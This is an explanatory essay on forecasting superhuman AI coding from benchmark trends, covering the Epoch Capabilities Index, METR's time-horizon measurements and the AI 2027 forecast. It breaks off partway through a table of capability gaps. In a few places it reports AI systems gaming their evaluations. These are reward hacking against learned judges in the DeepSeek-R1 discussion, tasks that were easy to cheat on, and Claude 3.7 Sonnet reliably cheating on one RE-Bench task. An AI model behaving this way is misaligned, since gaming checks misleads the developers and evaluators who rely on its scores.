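# Can benchmark trends predict superhuman coding when original reasoning is hard to measure?

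## What is being predicted, and from what

A forecast of superhuman coding is an estimate of the date by which AI will do the work of the best human software engineers, and do it faster and more cheaply. Forecasters mostly start from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring answers, which lets researchers compare AI models. The best models' scores have tended to rise fairly smoothly when plotted against release date, so a forecaster can extend the line into the future and read off a date.

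Most benchmarks consist of well-defined, self-contained and easily verified tasks, but a lot of human work is not like this, as the newsletter Understanding AI observed in April 2026. According to MIT Technology Review, the central question about recent progress is how far gains on easily verified tasks carry over to other work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) repeats MIT Technology Review's reporting.

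### The superhuman coder

The best-known version of the milestone comes from AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that a group of forecasters published in April 2025. The project's *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a superhuman coder as an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, while being much faster and cheaper. Specifically, the company must be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget, and each agent must finish coding tasks, on average, in a thirtieth of the time the company's best engineer needs. A company with 200 research engineers would need to be able to run 6,000 agents, each doing in a day what takes its best engineer a month.

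A superhuman coder's tasks are "experiment implementation but not ideation/prioritization", so it has to build whatever experiment someone asks for, but a human may still decide which experiments are worth running. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that the first such system would also match a median researcher at a leading company in research taste (skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue), but they left this out of the definition. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) later adopted a related milestone, the automated coder, which fully automates coding, to the point that the company would rather lose all its human software engineers than its AI for software engineering.

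### Benchmarks wear out

A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that the benchmark can no longer be used to tell them apart. This usually takes one to three years, according to *Interpreting ECI* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, lasted unusually long, but Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes it as clearly saturated, along with many classic reasoning benchmarks in science, mathematics and coding.

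Researchers can write harder tasks, but they must also measure how long skilled people take on them, which is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates this cost for 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Two human attempts per task would take 3,200 hours of specialist time, which could easily cost over a million dollars, not including task development.

Epoch AI's way round saturation is to join many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assumed that each model has a single capability C and each benchmark a single difficulty D, and that

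score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and α is a slope that differs from benchmark to benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit better scores 73%. But a model four units above the difficulty scores 98.2% and a model five units above it 99.3%, so the same improvement in capability that bought 23 points in the middle of the curve buys about one point at the top. That flat stretch is saturation. There is another at the bottom, where a benchmark is too hard to separate weak models.

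Many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, so a computer can search for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores at once. This makes two models comparable even if they share no benchmark. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and by mid-2026 the index drew on 41. Its units are arbitrary and it has no maximum. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and GPT-5, a 2025 model, at 150.

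Ho and colleagues say that no single number can capture a model's capabilities, and that they chose one for simplicity. Flaws in the underlying benchmarks also carry over to the index.

### Tasks with a check and tasks without one

A verifiable task is one whose success can be checked quickly and automatically. For example, an engineer gets a bug report with a failing test, changes the code, and runs the tests again. If the failing test now passes and the old ones still do, the job is probably finished, and a machine can check this in seconds.

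Now suppose the same engineer has to choose the architecture of a system that must last five years, including which parts to separate, which database to depend on, and which future demands to prepare for. This is a judgment task, meaning one with no quick, clear check of success. No test can show on the day of the decision whether the choice is right, and colleagues may well disagree about it. Better evidence comes in year three, when a new requirement takes either a week's work or a rewrite, but even then nobody knows how the rejected design would have fared.

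The two are harder to separate than their names suggest. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) points out that a test suite tries only a fraction of the possible inputs, so a program can pass every test and still be wrong on the others. A formal proof of correctness covers every input, but somebody must write the specification and the proof.

Original reasoning, meaning solving a problem for which no known method or close example exists, is even harder to score. A benchmark designer normally needs an answer key, but a problem with a known answer is no longer new. Its solution, or one very like it, may be in the model's training data, so a correct answer could be recall. One alternative is to pose unsolved problems whose solutions a program could check. Epoch AI has built a collection of open mathematical problems this way, and describes them as far from trivial to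 devise. This approach also fails for new ideas whose value a program can't confirm.

The alternative is to ask experts. This worked well at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the human contestants' solutions, and Epoch AI thinks other professions that regularly judge written work could do likewise. But the Olympiad's judges had decades of practice in marking that kind of answer. Elsewhere, human ratings are noisy and vary from person to person. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, calls human evaluation the gold standard but says it is expensive and difficult to scale. Designers who want to evaluate at scale use AI judges, which are imperfect, or compare a model's output with what humans produced, a compromise that *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* discusses.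 That comparison would penalise a good idea that no human had. Even an expert may have to wait months to see whether a research direction or a design succeeds.

### Why checkable skills may grow faster

The checks that make a task easy to score also make it easy to train on. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a reward based on how well it did, and shifts towards behaviour that received higher rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a clear early case. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program set each answer's reward by comparing it with the known result in mathematics or running the code against test cases. The training method then subtracted the group's average from each reward and divided by the standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right one gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6 (ignoring a further reward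 for correct layout), and the update makes the right ones more likely. Over 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, the program graded about 5.3 million answers. The model's average score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

No panel of software architects could grade 5.3 million designs. A developer can instead train a second model to imitate human preferences and use its scores as rewards, but a model under training tends to find outputs that score well without being good, a failure known as reward hacking. DeepSeek-AI avoided learned judges for reasoning tasks for this reason. It did use them for general tasks, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final round of training, because longer exposure could cause reward hacking. The model trained only with rule-based rewards remained limited at writing and at open-ended questions.

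If developers can push hardest on tasks whose answers are easy to check, we would expect faster progress on those tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) partly fits that expectation. On three of four measures, progress sped up with the arrival of "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of working and which developers train more heavily with reinforcement learning. These models improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. All three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

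The fourth measure, WeirdML, tests whether models can write working code for unusual machine-learning problems in five attempts and without outside tools. A program can score the results, yet Epoch AI found no acceleration on it. Epoch AI suggested that developers had not been training models for such conditions, but it also had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Automatic scoring may therefore make fast progress possible without guaranteeing it. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested several hypotheses about why AI agents are so much stronger on some tasks than others. It found little or no support for any of them, which it attributes mostly to the limits of the data and the method. Verifiability is thus a plausible but unproven explanation of uneven progress.

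### From a score to a date

Forecasting a superhuman coder from benchmark scores assumes that the trend will continue, that the scores measure the skill they are supposed to measure, and that this skill is enough for the job. An error in any of these assumptions can make the forecast too early or too late.

A straight line through the scores of models that came before reasoning models would have predicted too little progress, so any date read off it would have been too late. A forecast can also be too early if the trend slows, for instance because money runs short. A critic of AI 2027 argued in *Comments on AI 2027* that spending on AI research was growing unsustainably, so a milestone just out of reach in 2027 might slip to the mid-2030s or later. One of the forecasters replied that so sharp a slowdown seemed very unlikely. Small changes in the assumed shape of the curve can greatly change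 a long-range forecast. For example, one parameter in the AI Futures Project's model governs whether growth is faster than exponential. Changing it could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, according to *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

The assumption that the score measures the skill is harder to test, because the score is usually the only measurement available. Developers can tune models to do well on particular benchmarks, in which case scores overstate ability and the forecast is too early. Scores can also understate ability. Faulty questions keep a perfect model below 100%, and Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own domain. A company that built an AI almost entirely for coding could therefore reach the milestone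 while the ECI still suggested it was some way off.

Models that do better on one benchmark tend to do better on others, which is evidence that benchmarks measure something in common. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models identically. The median is 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories. But all 17 benchmarks measure work that can be scored, so the correlations provide little evidence about work that nobody has found a way to score.

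Even a perfect ranking would leave the size of each improvement unclear. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no good interval scale, meaning a scale like degrees Celsius, where each unit represents the same amount. Ho and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they extended their trend three years, to October 2028. The projected improvement equaled three more jumps the size of the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, but it isn't obvious what a model that much better could do at work. To be more concrete, they had to translate capability into the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete.

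Another claim is that the skill suffices. The forecasters use "gap" to mean a difference between what a benchmark tests and what the real job requires. Lifland and Jurkovic listed several gaps and estimated how long each would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. One is working without outside feedback, with no unit tests and only a vague description of what the project should deliver. Lifland's median was 6 months and Jurkovic's was 3, while outside forecasters from the firm FutureSearch gave 18. Lifland's 80% range ran from under a month to almost four years, which suggests that anyone estimating this had little evidence to use.

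The critic complained that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job needs, so new gaps appear once AI has closed the old ones. Forecasts that leave out gaps will be too early. But a forecaster can also include gaps that hardly exist, or that close by themselves as the model improves at something else. For example, thousands of fast agents might make up for mediocre judgment by building three designs and comparing them. A forecaster who assumed that good judgment was necessary would then predict too late a date. (This would help less with the five-year architecture, because the demands of year three would not arrive any sooner.) Errors can also cancel. If a trend speeds up and a gap turns out wider than expected, the predicted date could be right even though the forecaster was wrong about both.

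### Two questions that are easily confused

The same critic said the list omitted the most prominent gap, the ability of language models to come up with new ideas or paradigms. One of the forecasters answered that this skill "doesn't seem that necessary for superhuman coding", and added separately that AI could already do it to some extent and might not lag much behind in it. The first answer is about what the work of software engineers requires, which one could study without running any models, whereas the second is about AI's abilities.

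Evidence about whether AI can reason originally is often treated as settling whether it will become a superhuman coder, and vice versa. If the best engineers almost never need an idea without precedent, AI could meet the definition of a superhuman coder without ever having one, and showing that models only recombine known methods would not undermine the forecast. If engineers do need such ideas, even rarely, the forecast depends on whether models can produce them. A new proof of an old conjecture would then be relevant, but it wouldn't show whether the same ability carries over to a large codebase with unclear requirements.

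Judgment is also different from originality. Proving an open conjecture may take a completely new idea, but a proof checker can confirm the finished proof. The five-year architecture is nearly the opposite case, because a good designer will probably choose from well-known patterns but must choose well with no check available. The definition of the superhuman coder leaves out choosing experiments, but it includes every coding task that the best engineer does, and at that level coding includes design decisions. So someone could grant that AI can have new ideas and still doubt the forecast because they doubt AI's judgment.

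## METR's time-horizon trend, 2025 to 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts many models on one scale, but its scores do not correspond to particular amounts of work. METR instead measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate. If horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, a forecaster can calculate when they will reach a month or a year of work.

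### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. It uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking the shell script from four file names. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies, aiming for a factor of 30, while keeping all its functions. The longest tasks take about 30 hours. A program scores every task, so all of them are verifiable.

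METR then timed hired professionals, who had about five years of experience on average, as they attempted the tasks. The paper draws on more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. For example, if one engineer takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, whereas the ordinary average is two and a half. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

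Each AI model attempts each task about eight times. It works inside a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and manages its interactions with them. Each run counts as a success or a failure. On tasks with a graded score, a run succeeds if it reaches a threshold chosen to represent human performance.

Longer tasks are generally harder for models, so the success rate falls as human time rises. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted the curve

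p(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)),

where t is the human time for the task and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI formula. A computer searches for the values of h and β that best match the model's successes and failures. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

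Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If we take a factor of five, β is about 0.6 with logarithms to base 2. A model with a two-hour 50% horizon would complete 80% of 24-minute tasks, about 65% of one-hour tasks and about 35% of four-hour tasks. It would reach 99% only on tasks of about 36 seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

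The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often misread it as the length of time an AI can work alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so an agent's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running page of results, gives the example of GPT-5, which then had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

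The human testers in METR's comparison are also newcomers to each task, like a new hire or a freelancer. People who already know a project are much faster. In a small experiment on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues as its maintainers did.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on this plot means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time.

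### From seven months to less than four

In March 2025, METR estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The paper gives 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, while o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. That put o3 above the long-run trend, which Kwa and colleagues took as a hint that progress had sped up since 2024.

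The speed-up was modest at first. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 days for 2024 and 210 historically. Greenblatt had earlier seen reasonably compelling arguments for much faster progress, especially on easily verified programming tasks, which might have brought the horizon to eight hours by then. GPT-5 fell well short of that, at 2 hours 17 minutes. Progress in 2025 was therefore faster than the long-run trend predicted but slower than forecasts of a sudden jump implied.

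In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also removed or rewrote tasks that were confusing, had faulty scoring or were easy to cheat on. The estimated doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, at 197 days, though METR had to reuse its old estimates for models from before 2023. But the estimate fell from 165 days to 131 (with an interval of 107 to 161) for models since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024.

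Part of that change came from the tasks rather than the models. The revision cut the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and raised GPT-5's by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. Lowering early estimates and raising later ones makes the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and describes the trend as somewhat sensitive to which tasks are included.

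Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) later got almost the same figure, 129 days, for the period since 2023. Their paper, *The Customer Is the Builder*, is a study of whether companies will write their own software instead of buying it.

By May 2026, METR was again running out of tasks long enough to test new models. It added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its chart that month, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) addressed this on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take humans far longer than the original ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a human about a working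 week. The article also puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months.

The doubling time in METR's original plot was seven months, but some coverage of the update, including the MIT Technology Review report that Newsroom America summarises, gives it as four. Four months is close to the later estimates for models since 2023, and the two figures are easy to confuse because METR kept adding models to the same chart.

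| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| METR, version 1.1 | 2019 to 2025 | 197 days | 3.6 times |
| METR, version 1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Malo and colleagues | since 2023 | 129 days | 7.1 times |
| METR, version 1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| Faisal, on the November 2026 update | recent models | 3.6 months | 10 times |

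The forecast depends heavily on the doubling time. Suppose the best models have a horizon of one 40-hour week in November 2026. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would require a 50-fold increase, or about 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, this would take about 20 months, until mid-2028. At seven months per doubling, it would take about 40 months, until early 2030.

These dates are for 50% success. If the 80% horizon remains one-fifth as long, reaching 80% success would take another 2.3 doublings, or about 8 more months at the faster rate and 16 at the slower one.

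Both dates also assume that growth stays exponential. On data up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date). An S-shaped curve that levels off is harder to rule out, because its early part looks just like an exponential. METR had seen no sign of slowing, and without one, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of where the curve would level off.

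### Forecasts that the models overtook

On 14 January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra published predictions for the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest measured horizon, about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Since recent progress might have been faster than that trend, Cotra raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40.

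A few weeks later, METR estimated the horizon of the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. This was half of Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026, but ten months of the year remained. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt much too conservative. She put little weight on the exact 12-hour figure. She was persuaded more by Opus 4.6's results on the 19 software-engineering tasks longer than eight hours, of which it had solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Agents had also done some very precisely specified projects that would take a human weeks or months, such as writing a C compiler. She now guessed that the horizon on tasks like METR's would be over 100 hours by the end of 2026, if anyone could still measure it.

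The November result, a working week of about 40 hours, lies between Cotra's two forecasts. It matched her old 80th percentile for the end of the year more than a month early. But at a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would grow to only about 50 hours by New Year, half of her revised guess. The comparison is loose because the November tasks are longer and more open-ended than the ones she had in mind, but it suggests that she may have overcorrected.

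We can test the trend lines in a similar way by extending them 12 months from Opus 4.5, which came out in late November 2025 and had a horizon of 320 minutes under version 1.1. A doubling time of seven months gives 17 hours, less than half of the working week that METR's update reportedly found. A doubling time of 131 days gives 37 hours, which is close, and one of 89 days gives 92 hours, more than twice the reported figure. All three rates were available in January 2026 and came from the same chart. A forecaster mainly had to decide how far back to start the line, and the data gave little basis for that choice.

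The paper's own extrapolation also now looks too slow. Kwa and colleagues calculated that if the trend continued, models would reach a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. One month is only 2.1 doublings from the 40-hour horizon of November 2026. Models would reach it in mid-2027 at the recent rate, and in early 2028 even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, both before the predicted range begins.

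### How good the measurements are

The main weakness is in the data on the longest tasks, which forecasts depend on most. METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 that take eight hours or more, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

Having few long tasks also makes the intervals wide. Once a model solves most of the tasks, the point where its curve crosses 50% lies beyond nearly all the data, and a handful of successes or failures can move it a long way. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the November rate. Adding long tasks helps. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate with the original tasks and 2.3 times in version 1.1.

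The trend is less uncertain than the intervals make it look, because the models' horizon estimates share errors. Tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty for AI, so if METR happened to pick easy ones, it would overestimate every model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues were therefore more confident in the slope than in any single model's horizon.

Technical choices also affect the horizons. When METR moved the same tasks to new testing software, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. These changes were within the confidence intervals, but METR found that o3 and GPT-4o had scored significantly better in the old system. The form of the curve matters too. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) concluded that 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, but could not rule out anything from no change to 50% longer.

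METR also limits the time and the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) that each run may use. It checks whether the budget was sufficient, since a model that runs out partway fails a task it might have finished. With a larger budget, a model can try more approaches and check more of its work, so its horizon depends partly on how much computing the tester pays for. The chart omits that cost, which matters for predicting a superhuman coder because the definition requires one to be cheap as well as capable.

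Another worry is that AI companies train their models on tasks similar to METR's. Epoch AI notes that they have explicitly targeted programming and mathematics. METR keeps some tasks private, which makes it less likely that a model has memorised them, but a company can train on thousands of similar tasks without seeing METR's. The gains from such training are real and useful to engineers, but a forecast that treated METR's tasks as typical of an engineer's whole job would predict superhuman coding too early.

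#### Is each doubling the same size?

Measuring AI capability in working hours may not solve the problem Lewis raised, that capability has no scale with equal units. Hours are a familiar unit, but the trend line counts doublings, and a doubling from 5 minutes to 10 might be a much smaller improvement in the model than one from 5 hours to 10.

METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line with a curve that could rise at different speeds but never fall, and fitted one curve for all the models together. In a fuller version, they also gave each task its own difficulty, so that two tasks of equal length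 could differ. Their approach predicted success better than METR's on data held back from the fitting.

The fitted curve is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, meaning that longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as a tenfold increase.

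This could make the recent acceleration look larger than it is. GPT-4 (2023) has a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in version 1.1, and METR puts GPT-4o (2024) at about 6 minutes. Trend lines that start with these models begin on the flat stretch, where a small improvement produces several doublings, so the 131-day and 89-day estimates may both overstate the rate of growth.

It can't explain the later growth, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, already had a horizon of 60 minutes, well past the flat stretch. Reaching 40 hours in November 2026 took 5.3 doublings in 21 months, or one every 3.9 months. So growth stayed fast in the range where, according to Nguyen and Fithian, doublings are roughly comparable. Their curve relies on the same few long tasks as METR's, and it may bend again further up, where nobody has the data to check. They do not dispute the exponential growth. Their model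 doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force the horizons to follow a trend over time.

#### Errors in the human times

METR estimates the human time for each task from a few attempts or, for 29% of tasks according to Nguyen and Fithian, from an expert's judgment, but treats the estimate as exact. It also averages only the successful attempts, which can make a task look too short. If one engineer finishes in four hours and two others give up after eight, METR records four hours.

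In the LessWrong forum post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

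If all the human times are too long by the same factor, all the horizons are too long by that factor, so the line on the chart moves up but keeps its slope. The effect on a forecast is fairly small. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which would shift a predicted date by just over four months at the November rate. By comparison, choosing between a 3.6-month and a seven-month doubling time shifts the predicted date of a year-long horizon by around 20 months.

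The slope is reliable only if METR's recorded task times are off by about the same factor for short and long tasks. Suppose METR has its one-hour tasks right, but the tasks it records as 40 hours really take 20. The growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet would then be 4.3 doublings instead of 5.3, and the doubling time would be 4.9 months instead of 3.9. The true trend could also be steeper than the measured one if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, because an average engineer would then need longer for those tasks than METR recorded. ErnestScribbler could not test whether this happened.

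I would expect any such error to be worst for long tasks, because those are the ones METR mostly hasn't timed.

### Long tasks and original work

A model's time horizon can grow without its ideas getting better. An engineer who notices and fixes every mistake can finish a week of ordinary programming without having a new idea. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later reasoning model. GPT-4 failed 12 times by repeating an action that didn't work, and o1 failed that way twice. Mistakes in reasoning were about as common in both, with 6 for GPT-4 and 7 for o1, although o1's failures were on harder tasks. The researchers attributed most of the growth in horizons to improvements in reliability, recovery from mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use. These matter more in longer tasks, which have more steps at which something can go wrong.

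This still matters for predicting a superhuman coder, since much of the job may consist of such work. Some evidence also suggests that the trend isn't confined to the neatest tasks. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", including whether a task was novel, whether resources were limited and whether the environment changed while the model worked. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. If novelty were a barrier, progress on the messier half might have levelled off, but it didn't. However, a program scored even the messy tasks, and Kwa and colleagues did not rule out a meaningfully slower trend across the full range of a software engineer's work.

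METR's method is limited in measuring original reasoning in the strict sense, and adding more tasks won't fix this. METR needs someone who has finished a task, or who can estimate how long it would take, to assign it a length, and nobody can do that for a problem no one knows how to solve. A proof that took a mathematician three years doesn't become a three-year task either, because once it is published, the next person can look it up. Unsolved problems therefore can't be placed on the horizontal axis of the success curve, however good models become at solving them.

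Cotra discusses another reason that length is a poor stand-in for originality, which is that long projects can often be divided into shorter tasks. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, because each step depends on the one before. But on a month-long project, a team can write a design document, divide the work into pieces and do many of them in parallel. She suspects that most large software projects are collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. METR already excludes the simplest cases by counting a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. But it is unclear how many coherent, indivisible year-long software tasks exist.

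If very few projects can't be split into shorter tasks, a forecaster who waits for a 2,000-hour horizon will predict too late a date. In the extreme case, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, with some managing and others carrying out the pieces. Cotra doubts that this would fully work. People on large projects benefit from understanding the whole, and splitting a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who lack that understanding might itself take two months. Splitting it also takes judgment, much like choosing an architecture that has to last five years.

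Her one candidate for a task that truly takes a year is a mathematician struggling with a hard conjecture until a breakthrough comes. This is original reasoning, and METR's method can't assign it a length in advance. Well-organised agents may therefore complete software tasks that simply involve a lot of work sooner than the trend implies, but the trend provides little evidence about software tasks that take a long time because nobody knows how to do them.

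METR included judgment tasks in its November update, and models were weaker at them than at coding. But Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, so forecasters do not yet have a trend for such tasks to extrapolate alongside the one for coding.

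## The AI 2027 forecast of a superhuman coder

METR's trend covers only tasks that METR can measure. To predict from this trend when a superhuman coder will arrive, a forecaster must decide how long a time horizon the job requires and how much time to add for skills the tasks don't test. Lifland and Jurkovic gave their estimates for both in April 2025, so we can see how much of their predicted date came from data and how much from judgment.

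The AI 2027 forecast used two methods. The first extends METR's time-horizon trend until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. The second starts from a benchmark of AI research tasks and adds some months for each gap between that benchmark and a superhuman coder's job. Both methods run thousands of simulations, drawing each uncertain quantity from a range, so the result is a spread of dates. Professional forecasters from FutureSearch also made estimates for the second method.

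### Extending the time horizon

The forecast started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. METR's data showed the horizon doubling every seven months since 2019, or every three and a half months since 2024, though the faster estimate was based on few models. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months.

They disagreed most about the horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months of working time, and Lifland's was 10 years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland thought an AI that could do six-month tasks in a real company would probably be good enough. He raised this to ten years on METR's scale because METR's tasks lack some of the difficulties of real work, especially poor feedback, and METR's human testers were slower than a company's best engineers would be. This adjustment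 covers much of what the benchmark doesn't measure. It is a factor of 20, or 4.3 doublings, which would take about 19 months at his doubling time.

The forecasters also made two smaller corrections. They added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies' internal models are better than their released ones.

### When each doubling comes faster

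Lifland gave a 45% probability to steady exponential growth, 45% to faster-than-exponential growth and 10% to slower growth. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. In the faster case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. The sum of all of them is finite:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

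Infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. Counting from March 2025, the time horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. The first n doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, which gives the following times from a 15-minute start, before any of the other corrections:

| Required horizon | Doublings | Steady growth | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
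| 10 years (Lifland) | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,200 years (top of Lifland's range) | 23 | 104 months | 41 months |
| Infinite | no limit | never | 45 months |

Raising the requirement from 10 years to 1,200 years delays the superhuman coder by 31 months with steady growth, but by only four months with the faster curve. The forecast under the faster curve therefore depends little on how much harder the real job is than METR's tasks, which is difficult to find out.

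The argument for the faster curve is that longer projects don't keep requiring new skills. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* points out that people manage a twenty-year project by planning, remembering, dividing the work into stages and regrouping when something fails. An AI that mastered these skills could use them on a project of almost any length. It might then need fewer new skills to go from one-year projects to hundred-thousand-year projects than to go from one-second tasks to one-day tasks.

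The simulations also assume that AI speeds up AI research, which bends even the "steady" curve upwards. This helps explain why Lifland's median from this method was August 2027, which is before either curve would reach his ten-year requirement on its own.

### RE-Bench and the gaps after it

The second method starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of seven AI research and engineering tasks, such as writing a script to train a model or making existing code run faster. A program scores each solution on a continuous scale. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the tasks. They dropped one because a model could do well on it by luck, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it.

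The median human score was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 when it could make many attempts and keep the best (best-of-K). The forecasters counted the benchmark as saturated at 1.5, which beats about 95% of human attempts and is roughly what they thought the best human would average. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the record scores, assuming a ceiling of around 2.0, and it reached 1.5 in 2026. Their own ranges were wider, with Lifland and FutureSearch putting saturation between September 2025 and January 2031, and Jurkovic between August 2025 and November 2026.

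An AI that saturates RE-Bench is still solving small, self-contained problems where a score is always available. The forecasters therefore listed a series of milestones, each including all the earlier ones, and estimated the time between them. The table gives their median estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

| Gap | What the AI must now manage | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
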